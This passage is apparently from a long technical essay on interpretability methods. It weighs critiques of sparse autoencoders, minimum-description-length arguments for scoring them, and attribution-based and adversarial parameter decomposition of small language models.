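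The learned directions do hold information. An SAE with a fully random decoder missed 42% of the variation, nearly three times the 15% that the ordinary SAE missed. The random decoder is the cleaner test because a cosine similarity of 0.8 still leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free, which is a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual scores, not as a verdict on SAEs.

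### Structure that the network doesn't use

Some critics of SAEs distinguish features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations make a layer's statistics easy to describe. Features of the model are the variables its computations use, so the connections between layers should be few and simple when described in terms of these features.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and every point (x, y) in its data lies on a complicated curve. If the network treats x and y as unrelated, no part of it uses the curve. But the network computes its activations from x and y, so the curve still shows up in them, and an SAE could use hundreds of latents to represent it. Text has far more structure than any model can learn to use, and some of that structure will show up in the activations in the same way.

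Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much of an SAE's apparent success requires a trained network. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some copies, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In others, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent individual tokens) and randomized everything else. They also included the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if it had occurred before.

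They then trained SAEs on the residual streams, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active at a time. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether marked words in other passages activate the latent. Useless descriptions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models.

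An SAE for one layer of the largest model has 262,144 latents and 2.1 billion numbers. When all the network's weights are random, it has learned nothing for those numbers to describe. A short program with a random seed could regenerate the whole network, so the latents that can be described must come from the text. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse and that random layers either preserve or increase this sparsity, but they leave open which effect is larger.

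The average scores don't show a clear difference that the paper found between SAEs on trained models and SAEs on randomized copies when it measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In the randomized copies, latents at every depth tended to respond to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". In the trained models, later layers had more latents that responded to many different tokens, and short descriptions still captured some of these well.

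The study covers only one family of models. It shows that text alone can fill a very large dictionary with describable entries, but it doesn't show how many entries in a trained model's dictionary come from the text alone. Some single-token latents are probably features of the model as well as of the text, since a language model has to represent the current word.

### Many entries for a few variables

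A network that draws animals might use its early layers to work out which animal the user wants, and its later layers to draw it from 50 variables such as size, furriness and tail length. The later layers would use only the settings that produce a giraffe, not the concept of a giraffe, and they would draw a unicorn just as well given the right settings. An SAE trained on those layers would probably have separate latents for giraffes, elephants and so on, and a larger one might add a latent for fat giraffes. The SAE could easily have latents for 5,000 animals, even though the layer it was trained on uses only 50 variables.

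The penalty on activity pushes SAEs toward latents that represent combinations of properties. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of colored shapes. A dictionary can represent three colors and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary could instead have nine latents, one for each combination. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one, their sum has length √2, so a single "blue square" latent needs an activity of 1.41, while two separate latents need a total of 2. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is 29% lower. For three properties with ten possible values each, a dictionary needs 30 latents to represent the values separately and 1,000 to represent every combination.

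Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 small by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second SAE approximated each of the 49,152 directions with about four of its own 2,304 entries. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. Storing the directions this way takes about 2 million numbers instead of 38 million, but captures only 55% of their variation.

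The other 45% might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German physicist. A network that stores different facts about the two has to represent them differently, so a latent for a combination isn't always unnecessary.

Continuous quantities can take up even more latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports experiments with SAEs trained on points from a circle. Two coordinates describe every point exactly, but the SAEs could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc. If only one latent may be active at a time, ten evenly spaced directions leave an average squared error of about 0.03, and 100 leave about 0.0003. The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, so there is no clear size at which the dictionary is complete.

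Defenders of SAEs reply that the drawing network is a misleading example, because it performs a single task and the whole dictionary can be used for that task. A language model performs a huge number of tasks, but only a few at a time. An SAE with limited room can't devote a thousand latents to each task, so it may do better by listing the variables themselves. This argument weakens as dictionaries grow, because larger dictionaries have more room for each task.

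### Different dictionaries for the same layer

If an SAE divides up the activations somewhat arbitrarily, training it again should produce different entries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

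Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of them. On a much smaller Pythia model, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Across nine training runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other run was unrelated to them. The two dictionaries for Llama together contain about 223,000 different entries, and there is no reason to consider one dictionary more correct than the other. Perhaps each run finds a different part of an even longer true list. If so, the overlap should grow as dictionaries get larger and approach the full list, but Paulo and Belrose found that it shrank. This doesn't rule out a longer list, since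 small dictionaries may overlap mainly because they all contain the most common features.

The 30% figure also depends on how researchers train the SAEs. The Llama SAEs keep only the k largest activities, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a penalty on activity were more consistent. Longer training also increased the overlap. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 small and found counterparts for 94% of latents. However, those SAEs had a penalty on activity, and the comparison used only the decoder directions.

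Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the latents match real features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They combined 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, into 100-dimensional activations and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, yet they reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best design recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Most of the latents in those three dictionaries therefore correspond to no feature, even though the dictionaries are the right size. Fitting 20 active features into 100 dimensions is a demanding test, and it leaves out some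 of the ways real features occur together.

### New distinctions in larger dictionaries

Larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The other 879 mostly divided what the smaller SAE already represented into finer parts, and adding them tended to increase the error because the reconstruction then included the same information twice.

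By this measure, a little under half of the larger dictionary was new. These dictionaries are tiny by current standards. Leask and colleagues also found both kinds of latents in SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, but they didn't test dictionaries with millions of latents.

Finer divisions can also reflect real distinctions. In an earlier study, a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. An explanation needs to distinguish "sodium" from "helium" if the model's later layers process them differently, for example to predict different next words. Otherwise, one entry is enough. Neither the error in reconstructing a layer nor a readable description can show which is the case, because neither depends on what the later layers do.

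### Noise in the connections

A full explanation also has to state how latents affect one another. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on GPT-2 small have 1.07 billion direct connections between them. The strengths of these connections can all be computed from the 50 million numbers in the earlier SAE's decoder directions and the later SAE's encoder rows.

Olah and colleagues showed the resulting noise in a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and reads them out again. Its 2,000 weights imply 10,000 connections between features and readings, but only the 100 that link each feature to its own reading are wanted. If these have a strength of 1, the other 9,900 must have a typical strength of at least 0.2, according to the formula for the least possible interference. The squares of the unwanted strengths then add up to about four times those of the wanted ones. Olah and colleagues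 also trained a second network from different starting values. The wanted connections were strong in both networks, but the unwanted ones in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

Deleting weak connections doesn't solve the problem, because wanted and unwanted connections can overlap in strength, as they did in a more complicated toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions. A better test is to remove a connection and see whether the network does worse, but ten million latents have 100 trillion possible connections, too many to test one by one.

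For the one-layer language model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, this test was feasible only on a random sample of the 331 million connections. About 48% of the sampled connections improved the predictions on average, but a small minority provided most of the benefit. The paper estimates that 2.4% of all connections provide 90% of the total benefit. These number about 8 million, nearly three times the model's 2.9 million parameters. Getting 99% of the benefit takes about 45 million connections, or 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of removing one connection at a time, and removing many at once could do more damage than the sum suggests. In a separate experiment that ranked connections by a measure requiring less compute, keeping only the top 1%, or about as many connections as the model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

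Wanted connections can also be redundant. Olah and colleagues describe two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension. One weight can double both features, but a table of connections between features has a separate entry for each.

The unwanted connections are still part of what the network does. They may contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore the unwanted connections, but aren't fully convinced.

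### What the placement of directions adds

Mendel argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that even a perfect list of features would leave something out. Suppose an SAE rebuilt every activation exactly and each of its 100 million latents had an accurate description. If superposition were the whole story, someone with only the descriptions should be able to build an equivalent layer by assigning the features to any set of nearly perpendicular directions.

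Language models represent the days of the week and the months as points, each set arranged in order around its own circle. A network could use the circle of days to find the day three days after any other by turning three sevenths of the way around. If the directions for the seven days were scattered at random, it would need a separate rule for each day. Descriptions of the individual features leave out the circle. Including the decoder matrix would preserve it, but Mendel doesn't accept a giant table of numbers as an explanation, whether it is the decoder matrix or the network's own weights.

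The numbers in a dictionary are therefore not all repetition, but knowing how the directions are arranged would greatly reduce how many numbers are needed. In GPT-2 small, seven directions for the days of the week take 5,376 numbers. If we know that the days are evenly spaced around a circle, two perpendicular directions, or 1,536 numbers, are enough to specify the circle's plane and the starting point.

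It is unclear how common such arrangements are. Researchers noticed the circles partly because they are easy to see in two dimensions. Mendel suspects there is much more structure of this kind, because related features cluster together when researchers draw maps of a dictionary. A general theory may explain how networks arrange their features, but Mendel also takes seriously the possibility that each arrangement needs its own explanation. Describing them all could then make the full explanation even longer.

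## How many bits does a sparse code save?

A dictionary can be larger than the layer it describes and still shorten a record of the layer's activity. The record includes the dictionary only once, but every token adds a new set of activations, and a few active latents may take less space than hundreds of activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses this idea to score SAEs.

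### A code in two parts

They imagine a sender who wants to pass a layer's activations on to a friend, within some agreed error. The sender first transmits the SAE's decoder, which contains the dictionary. For each token, the sender then transmits only the active latents and their strengths, from which the friend rebuilds the activations. The friend doesn't need the encoder, which only helps the sender choose the latents. For n tokens, the total length is

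total bits = bits for the dictionary + n × bits for one token's latents

The minimum description length (MDL) principle favors the explanation with the shortest total description. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply it to SAEs whose error stays within the agreed limit, and call the one with the shortest description the MDL-SAE.

If L₀ latents are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, one token takes at most

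L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because it takes log₂ D bits to say which of D latents is meant. Their example is an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 65 active latents out of about 25,000 and 7 bits per strength. Each index takes 14.6 bits, so a token takes about 1,405 bits.

They compare this with two extremes. One is sending the 768 activations directly, which takes 5,376 bits at 7 bits each. The other is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible context of 128 tokens, so only one latent is active at a time. They calculate that this takes 13,993 bits.

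Both comparison figures need correcting. Activations can be negative, unlike the strengths of latents, so at the same precision they need an eighth bit for the sign, for a total of 6,144 bits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so identifying one of the possible 128-token contexts takes 128 × 15.6, or about 1,999 bits. Adding 7 bits for the strength, as the formula requires, gives 2,006. The published figure of 13,993 comes from multiplying 1,999 by 7 instead. The SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but its lead over the one-latent code is much smaller than in the published figures.

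These figures leave out the dictionary. The number of bits needed to send it doesn't depend on n, so its share per token shrinks toward zero as the sender transmits more tokens. Later work often leaves it out too. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) assumes that sender and receiver have agreed on the SAE in advance, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures an explanation's conciseness by the bits needed for the latents.

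Leaving the dictionary out of the count is reasonable if its size is fixed, but not if it grows with the data. Suppose the sender has 300 million tokens to transmit and gives each token's activations their own latent. Identifying one of 300 million latents takes 28 bits and encoding its strength takes 7, so the formula gives only 35 bits per token for this useless dictionary, a fortieth of the SAE's figure. Counting the dictionary raises this to about 6,180 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this result by giving a latent to every possible context, not just those in the data, which makes the index very long.

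### Why the shortest code lies between the extremes

A larger dictionary can usually reach the same error with fewer active latents, but each index becomes longer. For the GPT-2 SAE, doubling the dictionary adds one bit to each of the 65 indices, so the code gets shorter only if the larger SAE needs at least three fewer active latents.

An informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* had already proposed using this trade-off to define features, as "the simplest factorization of the activations". It writes the activations as a product A = SD, where S contains the latents' strengths on every input and D is the dictionary. To measure the information in both matrices, the researchers sorted each matrix's entries into 100 bins by size and assigned more bits to entries in rarely used bins. They tried this on artificial data with a known number of features compressed into 32 dimensions.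 Dictionaries with the true number of features gave the best trade-offs between error and total information. The note suggests that the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist.

Ayonrinde and colleagues found a similar minimum in real data, though they used MNIST's images of handwritten digits rather than a network's activations. They trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities and compared the ones that had a squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each strength to about 5 bits changed this error by about 0.0001.

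In narrow SAEs with many active latents, the strengths took up most of the code, and the latents looked like small fragments of digits. In very wide SAEs with few active latents, the indices made the code long, and the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest code came from an SAE in between, whose latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This supports the idea that short codes favor reusable parts, but because there was no network to explain, it can't show that a network uses those parts.

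Minimizing description length also limits how finely a dictionary divides concepts. The usual penalty on activity favors SAEs with extra latents for combinations such as "blue square". Suppose that two concepts, A and B, each occur on 10% of tokens and are either present or absent. A dictionary can have one latent for each concept, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". Ayonrinde and colleagues measure each latent's description length by its entropy, the smallest average number of bits needed to send its value. The table applies their method to two cases.

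| How often A and B occur together | Active latents per token, with two or three latents | Bits per token, with two or three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens, as expected by chance | 0.20 or 0.19 | 0.938 or 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 or 0.12 | 0.938 or 0.685 |

Counting active latents favors three latents in both cases. Counting bits favors three only when A and B usually occur together.

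### What independent additivity adds

The bit counts in the table are for a sender that encodes each latent separately. Encoding the latents jointly would take 0.938 bits in the first case and 0.680 in the second with either dictionary, because both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations. Description length would then be no reason to prefer one dictionary over the other.

Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active latents must be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one. If people had to know which other latents were active before they could interpret one, they would have far too much to keep track of, since 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs. The requirement excludes decoders that combine latents nonlinearly, even when those would give a shorter code.

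Latents can also form a hierarchy, in which a "bird" latent can be active only when "animal" is. The sender then encodes whether "bird" is active only on tokens where "animal" is active, which always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for "bird" and "any other animal". But the saving is tiny for rare concepts. If animals occur on 10% of tokens and birds on 2%, the hierarchy takes 0.541 bits per token instead of 0.544.

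Neither a short code nor independent additivity guarantees that each latent represents one concept. If two concepts usually occur together, merging them into one latent saves an index and a strength, even if the network uses them separately. Mencattini and colleagues analyze this with artificial concepts that have perpendicular directions and are either on or off. If every latent represents one concept, the average error plus the average number of active latents equals the average number of active concepts. With three concepts active on average and only two latents allowed, the average error is at least 1. An SAE that mixes concepts can have a lower error when the concepts it mixes occur together.

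Their exact results depend on these simplifications, but the general conflict would remain without them, because requiring pure latents can never shorten the best achievable code and often lengthens it. So the SAE with the shortest description length may not be the one people find easiest to interpret.

### When the dictionary pays for itself

The GPT-2 SAE comes from a set that Bloom (2024) describes in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Its dictionary has 24,576 latents, and an average of 65.47 are active at layer 8. With these figures, the code takes 1,413 bits per token, slightly more than the published estimate.

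At 8 bits per number, the dictionary takes up 24,576 × 768 × 8, or about 151 million bits. The code saves about 4,700 bits per token compared with sending the activations at 8 bits each, so the savings match the size of the dictionary after about 32,000 tokens, the length of a short book. With the 7-bit figure for the activations, this takes about 38,000 tokens. With 8-bit activations and a dictionary stored at 32 bits per number, the format that Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* lists for another SAE in the set, it takes about 128,000.

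All of these are small amounts of text for a language model. Bloom trained the SAE on 300 million tokens. Spread over that many, the 8-bit dictionary adds only half a bit per token, so Ayonrinde and colleagues were right to treat the addition as negligible here.

The size of the saving is more doubtful, because the code is lossy. The SAE reproduces 92.6% of the variation in the activations, while sending them at 8 bits each reproduces almost all of it. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair", but the effect is large. Allowing the direct code to miss 7.4% of the variation too would mean that it needs at most

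768 × ½ log₂(1/0.074) ≈ 1,440 bits

per token. This is the theoretical limit for the hardest case, where the activations vary equally in every direction and follow a bell curve. A practical code would need somewhat more, but activations that vary much more in some directions than in others would need less. If 100 of the 768 directions carried 90% of the variation, for example, the limit would drop to about 540 bits.

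Most of the 4,700 bits saved therefore come from accepting errors, not from sparsity. Against the 1,440-bit code, the SAE saves only 27 bits per token and needs about 5.6 million tokens to save as many bits as its dictionary takes up. If the activations vary unequally enough, it may never save that many.

The SAE's code could also be shorter than the formula gives. The order of the 65 latents doesn't matter, so the sender can transmit them as an unordered set, which saves about 300 bits. Giving common latents shorter codes would save more. These formulas are too rough to determine whether the SAE saves any bits at equal error, so that has to be measured.

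*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller code that allows comparisons at equal error. It adds up the bits needed to record which parts of the dictionary are active, their strengths, any error above a chosen level, and each token's share of the dictionary itself. The researchers chose that level by distorting the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until its performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation were essentially unaffected when 20% of the variation was missing, while depth estimation tolerated about 10%.

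They then compared ordinary SAEs with dictionaries made of blocks. A block is a small group of directions that switch on together, so it can represent a point on a curve or surface with a single index. Suppose both kinds of dictionary contain 24,576 directions, of which 48 are active. An SAE needs about 497 bits to identify the active ones. If the directions form 8,192 blocks of three, identifying the 16 active blocks takes only about 164 bits, although both codes must also include the 48 strengths.

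Block dictionaries gave shorter codes than SAEs at all the error levels tested. The best block size was two to four directions in the design with the clearest result and one to three in another, and Fel and colleagues trust the general advantage of blocks more than any particular size. In an older vision model, a single block responded to curves at every angle, while neurons and SAE latents each covered a narrow range of angles. Some of the extra length of SAE codes therefore comes from using many entries for one continuous variable. But all the tests had at least eight active blocks, so they don't show how much any dictionary saves compared with using no dictionary.

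### Sending the text instead

If the friend already has GPT-2, the sender can transmit the text instead of the activations, and running GPT-2 on it reproduces every activation exactly. This takes far fewer bits. In the one-latent code, the 1,999-bit index encodes all 128 tokens of the context, and the sender repeats nearly all of them for the next token. A sender who transmits the text in order adds only the newest token each time, at 15.6 bits. GPT-2's predictions can compress the text further, to about 4.8 bits per token, which is its average loss of 3.3 nats converted to bits.

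If the friend doesn't have GPT-2, we can send the model once, followed by the text. Its 124 million parameters take about 4 billion bits at 32-bit precision. Beyond about 2.7 million tokens, sending the model and the text takes fewer bits than sending the SAE's code. The table compares the options for 300 million tokens.

| What the sender transmits for layer 8 | Bits sent once | Bits for each token | Average bits per token | Variation missed |
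|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at 8 bits each | 0 | 6,144 | 6,144 | Rounding only |
| A separate latent for each token | 1.8 trillion | 35 | 6,179 | Rounding only |
| SAE dictionary and active latents | 151 million | 1,413 | 1,414 | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 and the text | 4 billion | 15.6 | 29 | None |
| The text, if the friend has GPT-2 | 0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | None |

The text also provides the activations of every other layer without any extra bits. Bloom's twelve SAEs together have about 505 active latents per token, so sending all their codes would take about 10,900 bits per token.

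By this arithmetic, the SAE compresses activations only when the sender and the friend ignore where the activations came from. It doesn't compress the network, because a friend who has only the dictionary can't work out which latents a new text would activate. It also doesn't compress the network's behavior, because turning the reconstructed activations into predictions still requires GPT-2's later layers. Those predictions are worse too, with a loss of 3.45 instead of 3.3. Sharkey's argument for describing a network together with its data had the same problem.

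A defender of SAEs can reply that recomputing activations explains nothing. The friend ends up with 768 exact numbers and no idea what they represent, whereas the SAE gives 65 separate parts that might each have a readable label. Independent additivity makes this reply more precise. It rules out "run the network on the text" as an explanation, because GPT-2 doesn't compute its activations by adding up a separate contribution for each token. Erik Jenner had asked Sharkey for this kind of restriction.

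Independent additivity ensures that the friend can add the parts up, but not that any part means something on its own. Any decoder that just adds up directions satisfies it, even when the raw activations are sent. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this in their GPT-2 comparison, although they also describe raw activations as too entangled to interpret.

A short code doesn't show that the parts matter to the network, either. Heap and colleagues used SAEs with 262,144 latents, 32 of them active, on both trained and randomized language models. Because the researchers chose both numbers in advance, the formula with 7-bit strengths gives 800 bits per token for both kinds of model, and only the error can differ.

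Even if the labels were perfect, at ten words each the friend would have to read about 650 words of the SAE's code to learn what layer 8 represents at a single token. A shorter account of the network would have to start from its weights, since the weights and the text determine every activation.

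## Can the weights be split into parts that add up to the network?

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few parts needed on any one input. A dictionary describes the network's internal states, whereas these parts make up the weights that compute those states.

In the versions that researchers have tried on language models, each part belongs to a single weight matrix and is the product of two vectors. Such a part is a subcomponent. A matrix W then becomes

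W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A subcomponent multiplies its input by v, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products to get a single number. Its output is u times that number, so v determines what the subcomponent reads from the input and u determines what it writes.

Consider a layer with three inputs and two outputs, where the first output is x₁ + x₃ and the second is x₂ + x₃. Three subcomponents make up its weights:

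| Subcomponent | Reads (v) | Writes (u) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1) |

When only x₃ is active, only C affects the output, so removing A and B changes nothing. The layer has six weights, but the three subcomponents have 15 numbers in total, so even this description is larger than the layer. The same can happen in a real model. An attention matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns has 589,824 weights, and each of its subcomponents has 1,536 numbers, so more than 384 subcomponents have more numbers than the matrix.

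### From gradients to random ablation

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used the minimum description length principle to motivate three requirements for the parts. They should be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original weights; minimal, meaning that as few as possible are needed on each input; and simple, meaning that each does as little as possible. Treating the whole network as one part would satisfy the first two requirements but not the third.

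Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, gives each part its own value for every weight in the network. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output, and keeps only the parts with the largest effects. Training adjusts the parts so that the kept ones reproduce the network's original output. A further penalty pushes each part's matrices toward sums of only a few products uvᵀ.

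Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they thought they knew. It found one part for each feature in Elhage and colleagues' model of superposition, and one for each of the 100 functions in the 50-neuron network. The second network is a weaker test than it seemed, given Bhagat and colleagues' later results. Each part takes up as much memory as the whole network, so splitting a network into 10,000 parts would take 10,000 times the network's memory.

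Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced this cost in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) by using subcomponents of single matrices. They also replaced the gradients with a second network, trained to predict how much each subcomponent matters on each input. Its prediction g, the causal importance, runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). To test the predictions, they multiply each subcomponent by

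m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training penalizes changes in the network's output, which discourages wrong predictions of 0, and it penalizes large values of g, which discourages unnecessary predictions of 1.

This version worked on the same toy models and was more stable. But a mechanism that involves several matrices now shows up as several subcomponents, which researchers have to group afterwards.

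### Excluding a lookup table

Checking only that the output stays the same when all the unimportant parts are removed doesn't rule out useless splits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which each input in the dataset has its own part, which produces the right output for that input by itself and is marked as important only for that input. One last part brings the total to the original weights and is marked as never important. The parts add up to the network and each input needs only one of them, but they form a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works.

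A network with a single weight shows how to catch this. Suppose the network computes y = 2x and the dataset has three inputs. There is one invented part for each input, each a weight of 2, and a last part of −4 brings the total to 2. On the first input, the first part alone gives the right answer. If the other parts didn't matter there, switching any of them on wouldn't change the output. But adding the second and third parts to the first makes the weight 6, and adding only the last part makes it −2.

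The requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination therefore excludes the lookup table. It also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the first input and another set explains the second, a network containing both sets should still handle both inputs.

Setting the parts to random strengths tests only typical combinations. Suppose 10,000 unimportant parts each affect one output by 0.01 at full strength, half of them raising it and half lowering it. Random strengths typically change the output by about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. Switching on only the parts that raise the output would change it by 50.

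Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversary, which repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the unimportant subcomponents to do as much damage as possible. Training makes the decomposition withstand both random and adversarial strengths. They call the method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

In practice, the explanation is much larger when its subcomponents are selected against an adversary. After "The princess lost", the language model in the study gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Selection without an adversary reduced the explanation to six subcomponents, which on their own raise the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female from one word to the next, and two respond to the verb "lost" and favor a pronoun. But when an adversary controlled the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. Selection against an adversary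 left 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. The six-part explanation is easy to read because it leaves out most of the computation, including whatever keeps the model from predicting other words instead.

Testing against an unlimited adversary would be too strict, however. In a network that computes in superposition, inactive circuits produce small errors that normally cancel, much like the 10,000 parts above. An adversary could make these errors add up instead, so that every inactive circuit looks important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the errors on any one text. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

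### A small language model in 9,972 parts

They applied VPD to a language model with four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters. They split up the 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of those parameters, and left the vocabulary tables whole. They allotted 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 ended up in use, meaning that each had an average importance above one millionth. An average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

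The table shows how well the model predicts text when its subcomponents replace its matrices. The last column gives the pretraining compute recovered, which here means the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
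| Important ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Switching off the subcomponents assigned zero importance raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so together they still matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these results with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for a sparse autoencoder on a single layer of GPT-4. Recovering 8% to 27% with every layer replaced looks better, but the comparison is rough. The small model was trained on about 780 tokens per parameter, so even a tiny rise in loss is probably equivalent to losing a large share of its training.

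Results are worse under a longer adversarial search. The adversary's damage is the KL divergence between the altered and original predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1.4 |
| 80 | 3.8 |
| 160 | 25 |
| 320 | 40 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of about 8. After 160 steps, the adversary can make the model far worse than that by changing only subcomponents that supposedly don't matter. Some of this may be the harmless noise described above, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a much more robust decomposition is possible.

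They also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This was also true for the same number of active parameters, a comparison that accounts for the different sizes of subcomponents and latents. But transcoders normally learn to match each MLP's output, while VPD learns to preserve the model's final predictions. When the transcoders were also trained on final predictions, VPD no longer did better. The best transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

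Those transcoders had always received the original model's activations as input. Transcoders of the same kind raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 across all setups. This suggests that the transcoders had partly adapted to their training conditions, while the subcomponents had stayed closer to what the MLPs do.

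The size of a VPD decomposition is also more stable than that of a dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of subcomponents allotted from half to four times the original, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of live transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

The subcomponents are less stable. The researchers retrained VPD from different random values and matched each subcomponent's vectors with the most similar ones from the other run. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders and 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. VPD therefore seems to find a consistent number of parts in the model, but not the same parts each time. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest, against 57% of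 latents in a similar test of transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues take this as evidence that VPD doesn't split features. The instability between runs weakens that evidence, because parts that rarely match anything in another run will rarely have two matches.

VPD's clearest advantage is that it covers attention, which transcoders leave unchanged. An attention layer contains several heads, which attend to earlier tokens separately, and a single behavior can involve many heads. The layer's query and key matrices together determine which tokens each head attends to. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, in the model's second layer, one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that had shown it strongly.

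They also edited the model by hand. One subcomponent responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its output to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, but doesn't show which mechanism it altered.

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes its method, VPD, as more or less ready for models that people care about. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader doubted that VPD would find the most important circuits, because it looks for parts that matter on few tokens, while a circuit for deception might be active on many. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are almost always active, such as the two behind attention to recent tokens. He conceded that it would struggle to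 separate many circuits in the same layer if all were active at every position.

### How large are the parts?

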